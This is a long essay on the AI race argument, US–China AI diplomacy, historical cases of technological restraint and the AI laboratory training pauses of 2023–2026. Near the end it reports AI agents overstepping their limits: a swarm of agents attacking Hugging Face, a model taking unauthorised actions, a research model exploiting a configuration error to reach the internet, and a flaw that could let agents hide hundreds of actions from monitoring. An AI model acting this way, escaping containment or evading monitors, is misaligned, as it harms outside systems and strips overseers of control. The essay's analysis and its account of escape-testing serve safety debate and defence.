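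Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more caution holds in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams when everyone's skill is public. But in that model, chance sets the teams' skill. A real country has to spend more to lengthen its lead, and its rival can do the same. If both double their spending, the gap may stay the same while both reach the dangerous stage sooner.

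*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises further objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. He assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then persuade or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. He feared lasting totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. He also assumed that the leading country would use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

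The investor Marc Andreessen recommended the same policy but saw almost none of the danger. He dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people as a category error. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In the payoff example, racing is the right choice for someone who puts p near zero, whatever the other side does. Opponents of racing therefore have to convince Andreessen that the risk is real. Aschenbrenner already thinks it is, so they have to give him a reason to doubt that a lead would reduce it.

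Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) also drew on accelerationism, the view that people should push technological and economic growth as fast as possible. An online movement called effective accelerationism had formed around this idea in 2022. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour ever larger and more intelligent civilisations. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls for deliberately propelling technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". Kurzweil offered that law as a prediction, but Andreessen treats it as a goal that people must work to achieve. Accelerationists who campaign against regulation also seem to believe that regulation could slow AI down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can slow it.

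American governments of both parties have used the race with China to argue for their AI policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every private conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China, whatever the officials said in public. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and by September 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

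Trump has also used the "someone else will" argument to defend selling chips to China, the rival in this race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but warned that if America refused, "they'll make them themselves". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". If Bessent is right, refusing to sell could delay China by several years. Trump's argument works only if such a delay matters little, which someone who believes the race is close cannot easily claim.

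### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. Washington had repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which would be odd if it believed it was racing. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had reached a similar view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so these are not independent opinions.

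Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, the race that does exist is mostly between American companies.

Some evidence points the other way. Besides Alibaba's plan, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Most of this is consistent with a country that wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, a much broader aim than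 reaching superintelligence first. But a secret government project would leave little public trace, so China's public behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between American companies, the United States can regulate most of the competitors without China's agreement. So far it has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they later promised to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

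### What talk of a race does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had already warned that talk of a race could do harm before any race existed, by making governments feel insecure and less willing to cooperate. They also warned that a real race would encourage competitors to neglect safety, and that a victory could concentrate power in very few hands.

During the Cold War, for example, a false belief about a missile race helped start a real one, although the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons to arm. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States enlarged its own force partly for that reason. By 1961 satellite photographs had revealed only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then spent much of the 1960s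 catching up.

Transformer draws on a study, co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, of how technology companies promoted the race with China in Washington through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Many of these companies stood to gain from lighter regulation. The study is good evidence of who spread the idea but weaker evidence that they changed policy, because officials might have wanted to beat China anyway, as Biden's officials apparently did in private.

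Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence draws regulators towards hypothetical systems and away from present harms such as workplace surveillance. It cites Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025 on his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Any influence that fear of superintelligence may have had on American rules soon gave way to concern about falling behind.

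The public seems less convinced by the race argument than officials are. Roussel and colleagues report a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the poll measured what people wanted, and someone can want a halt and still think it impossible. To measure the effect of inevitability language, a researcher would have to ask people both what they want and what they think is possible, preferably after showing different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

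### Against a crash programme

Some people who accept that the United States and China are rivals still oppose a rush to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They thought China would notice such a project and try to stop it. China could spy on the project, sabotage it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They expected each side's fear of such attacks to deter both from bidding for dominance, and called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction". They also warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be defeat.

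Deterrence of this kind works only if sabotage is possible and the threat is believable. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might not work, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They add that states might take that risk if a rival were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. So the threat may be weakest in the early years, when stopping a project would be easiest. If the threat fails, a crash programme could proceed undisturbed, but the danger of losing control would remain.

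Wang's emphasis has changed. Transformer describes a letter of his that echoed the argument that America must win at all costs. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that he asked researchers to depart from the "default path". In the payoff example, a change like this amounts to a higher estimate of p. Restraint could become stable if enough leaders on both sides shared that higher estimate, but one company's chief AI officer has little power to make that happen.

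### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing started discussing AI risks while still competing hard. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Officials from both governments had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces their two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China wrote "AI".

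Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could be important if one optimistic government is enough to start a race, because evidence that both governments trust may bring their estimates of the danger closer together. But a test of how well a model can break into computers measures its skill as well as its danger, so each government would be telling its rival how far ahead or behind it is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that information usually makes a hostile race worse.

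Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is no easier to enforce.

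The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, but this was a large change for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China win. Competition continued, and in the same week the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with that competition.

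The agreements between the United States and China cover accidents and the use of AI in war, but do not limit how fast either country can build AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said China was near enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

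Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would require both governments first to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which incidents to pass on. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Reporting rules would not limit how fast anyone builds AI, but a government that wanted to enforce a limit would need similar reports from its own companies.

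## Attempts to slow AI and the record of technologies held back, 2022–2026

People tried to hold back many technologies before AI, and the record of those attempts bears on the claim that restraint is futile. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thought that those who worried most about superhuman AI had hardly looked at this record. Grace (2022) joked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they had spent fifteen years trying to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" and, when that proved hard, had called it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop the dangerous kind.

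### Grace's case that restraint is ordinary

Grace said only that someone should "probably" slow down some AI research. She mainly objected to a double standard. She thought that if designing a benevolent superintelligence deserved years of effort despite enormous difficulties, so did slowing AI down.

She also argued that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. From the 1970s until the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine is the better example of a technology being held back. Nobody was trying to delay penicillin,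 which was very hard to purify, so it shows only that a valuable technology can go a decade without serious development.

Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk treat every nonzero force as unlimited, and dismiss as worthless any delay that can't last forever or any rule that won't stop every dangerous project.

She thought coordination often needs no treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. But the builders have to believe the information, and people who expect to succeed where others would fail may not believe it.

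Like others who have modelled the race, Grace found that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is high enough. She also described a case in which one side should hold back even though the other is racing. Suppose an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work also reaches the other. If both race, the risk is 7 per cent whoever wins. If one side works only on safety, it will certainly lose, but the winner's AI will be about half as dangerous, so the risk falls to 3.5 per cent.

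This result is sensitive to how much worse a rival's victory would be. If racing would give each side an even chance of winning, the same calculation favours racing once a rival's safe victory is worth less than about 93 per cent of one's own. Most people who want to race think the gap in value is far larger. Grace replied that any people with a vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating a good future.

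### Five technologies that people held back

AI Impacts collects cases of restraint in a list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. One is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The group estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but no country does it on a large scale. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value to avoid harming others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three of these cases, which Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger had studied: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

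The researchers looked for examples of restraint, so their cases can show that it happens but not how often attempts succeed. Results also vary widely between technologies.

| Technology | Who held back | How long | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | Short delay, then work under safety rules |
| Human cloning | Scientists and governments in most countries | Since 1997 | No confirmed case |
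| Biological weapons | The United States from 1969, other countries by treaty from 1975 | Still in force | American programme ended, secret Soviet one grew |
| Nuclear power | Voters, regulators and electricity companies in some countries | Since the 1970s | Slower growth, and a complete stop in a few countries |
| Supersonic airliners | US Congress from 1971, regulators from 1973 | About half a century | One small European fleet, which retired in 2003 |

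In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses, and the scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied until the Asilomar conference seven months later. The field was small, most of its researchers depended on public grants, and the moratorium was meant to be temporary. It barely slowed the technology, since by 1978 scientists had bacteria that produced human insulin.

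Of the five technologies, human cloning has come closest to a complete stop. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep from an adult's cell, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person, even though no US federal law specifically bans human cloning. But few people want a clone, and the method is still dangerous. The Chinese team placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy monkeys.

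Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, such as protecting a child from disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace found it notable that very different countries had, without an explicit agreement, held back from changing human genes, even though the changes might make them more competitive. But the advantage would take a generation to appear, so no government had to fear losing a war over it. By 2025 at least two American start-ups had raised money to work towards edited embryos, so this restraint may not last.

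Biological weapons are the worst precedent for anyone who wants a treaty. After signing the 1972 convention, the Soviet Union expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. An accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had no good inside account until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992. The cheating lasted nearly twenty years, but it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage over the United States, which still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

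Nuclear power shows that single countries can refuse a technology for decades. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to switch it on, and it never ran. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Other countries continued, and the world's reactors produced more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year, although their share of all electricity had fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent. Austria and Germany could refuse nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity, though some were dirtier.

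When the US Congress cut off money for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, the project's supporters warned that Europe would take the market. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 of the aircraft entered service, with two airlines. High fuel costs, noise and the American ban on supersonic flight over land kept other buyers away. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

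The people who said that someone else would build biological weapons and supersonic airliners were right, but the United States did not lose much by abstaining from either. The prediction that a rival will go ahead with a technology is therefore a good reason to follow only if the rival will gain something important.

This also limits what the five cases show about AI. None of the technologies involved offered a quick and decisive advantage over other countries. Nuclear weapons did, and nine countries now have them, although many more could have built them and chose not to. The cases refute the claim that people always develop a valuable technology as soon as they can. They are weaker evidence about a technology that might decide a war, which is what many people expect of superhuman AI. If Grace is right that such an AI would probably destroy its owner, it would offer no real advantage, but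 governments would have to be convinced of that.

### Whether AI is harder to hold back

AI differs from these technologies in ways that make restraint harder. A stolen AI model can be run on hardware that many companies own, whereas someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor. AI is also far more profitable than cloning, so many more investors and customers would oppose a halt. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, just as Biopreparat's laboratories looked much like drug research.

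The best argument that limits on AI could be enforced is that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips at sites that can use as much electricity as a city. These sites are easier to find than a biology laboratory. A limit on training would also deal with copying, because a model that was never trained can't be copied.

But such a limit would weaken over time unless governments tightened it. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, which thousands of companies could afford. Limits on large sites would also slow the improvement of algorithms, by an unknown amount, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Governments could therefore realistically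 delay the most advanced AI by years by controlling the supply of chips, but it is much less certain that they could prevent it for good.

### From a six-month pause to a ban, 2023–2025

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government required one, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

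Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so in Amodei's view studying their risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause whose only purpose is research on models. But governments could have used the time to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries, work that takes years and does not require a dangerous model.

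Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *Time* a week later, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike.

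In 2000 Yudkowsky had opposed even regulating nanotechnology and had told his supporters to evade any laws that restricted AI. He completed his reversal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky had once argued against a ban because a lone hacker might build AI, and he now gave that possibility as a reason for a very strict ban.

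Yudkowsky came to favour a ban because he had become much more pessimistic about building AI, not because he thought a ban would be easy. In 2001 he thought making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the work of building it, but by 2023 he thought nobody knew how to do it and that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. He estimated in 2001 that a failed attempt to give up AI would carry a 90 per cent risk of extinction. If going ahead carries the same risk, even a ban with a slim chance of success is the better choice.

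Most AI researchers are much less pessimistic. Grace's survey found that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. If going ahead carries a 10 per cent risk, a ban is the better choice under Yudkowsky's figures only if it is about 89 per cent likely to succeed. The threshold is this high because his figures make a failed ban nine times as dangerous as no ban. If a failed ban would leave the risk about the same, the only loss from trying is the benefits of AI that people miss in the meantime.

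Later appeals moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without calling for a slowdown. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign, and their companies continued developing AI.

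### The pauses of 2026

The first pauses by leading laboratories followed accidents rather than open letters. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

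| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The July attack |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents with its own models |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
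| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Precaution, with no incident |

By then "pacing" had replaced "pause". An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain level of ability appear in a country or in the world. Pacing can allow AI development to continue, so the word appeals to people who would never support a halt.

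In January, Amodei had called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. In his essay of 12 September, he wrote that companies had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

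Amodei proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Developers could advance a model beyond a certain level of ability only after producing evidence that it was safe. He also wanted limited exemptions from competition law, since rivals who agree to slow down may otherwise break it.

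Eight days after the essay, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and running its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access, set teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

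These pauses show that companies can stop when they are frightened enough, even with strong competitors close behind. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it remained one of the leading companies. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies can hold back for long, because each company was repairing a particular fault and resumed once it was satisfied with the repair.

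AI's overall progress did not visibly slow. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported for the period since September 2024. Three years of letters therefore had no effect visible in the index. The figures are little help in judging the pauses, because they predate OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay. Even a six-week halt to all progress would hold the index back by less than two points.

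### Since October 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported his statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' abilities to safety and alignment work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

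Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. He wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to keep people involved in AI development, where each model might otherwise quickly design the next on its own.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days was absurdly little. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. If six more generations of models separated today's AI from dangerous AI, the 14-day rule would add 12 weeks in total. The 90-day version would add about a year and a half, close to the time Amodei said would make a large difference, but only if Congress passed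 it and other countries did not catch up.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first concerns whether a pause is possible. The other two are reasons not to want one, even if every country agreed to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether he is resigned to advanced AI or in favour of it.

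*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thought the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This proposal answers part of the race argument, because a country can pause first without committing to a permanent pause. It could still lose some of its lead during negotiations, and the offer works only if China's leaders also fear the technology.

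Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and wrote that they would rather never build it than lose control of the future. In 2015 Altman had thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can refuse to build what it expects others to build. But he and Brockman also asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, which would make little sense if they thought restraint was hopeless.

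OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Companies can calculate perplexity with little computing, but the result depends on which text they use and how they divide it into pieces, so companies under a shared limit would all need to use the same test. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns later, when engineers train it to solve problems and use tools, so a company could make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity much.

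Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone knew the original date for its training run and will decide when to start it. In its October filing for an initial public offering, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because companies can face legal action for misleading investors in such documents. Anthropic still released new models on 9 November.

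Independent evaluators could eventually confirm dates like these. Mowshowitz wrote that the laboratories have so far let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. With access to OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by late October.
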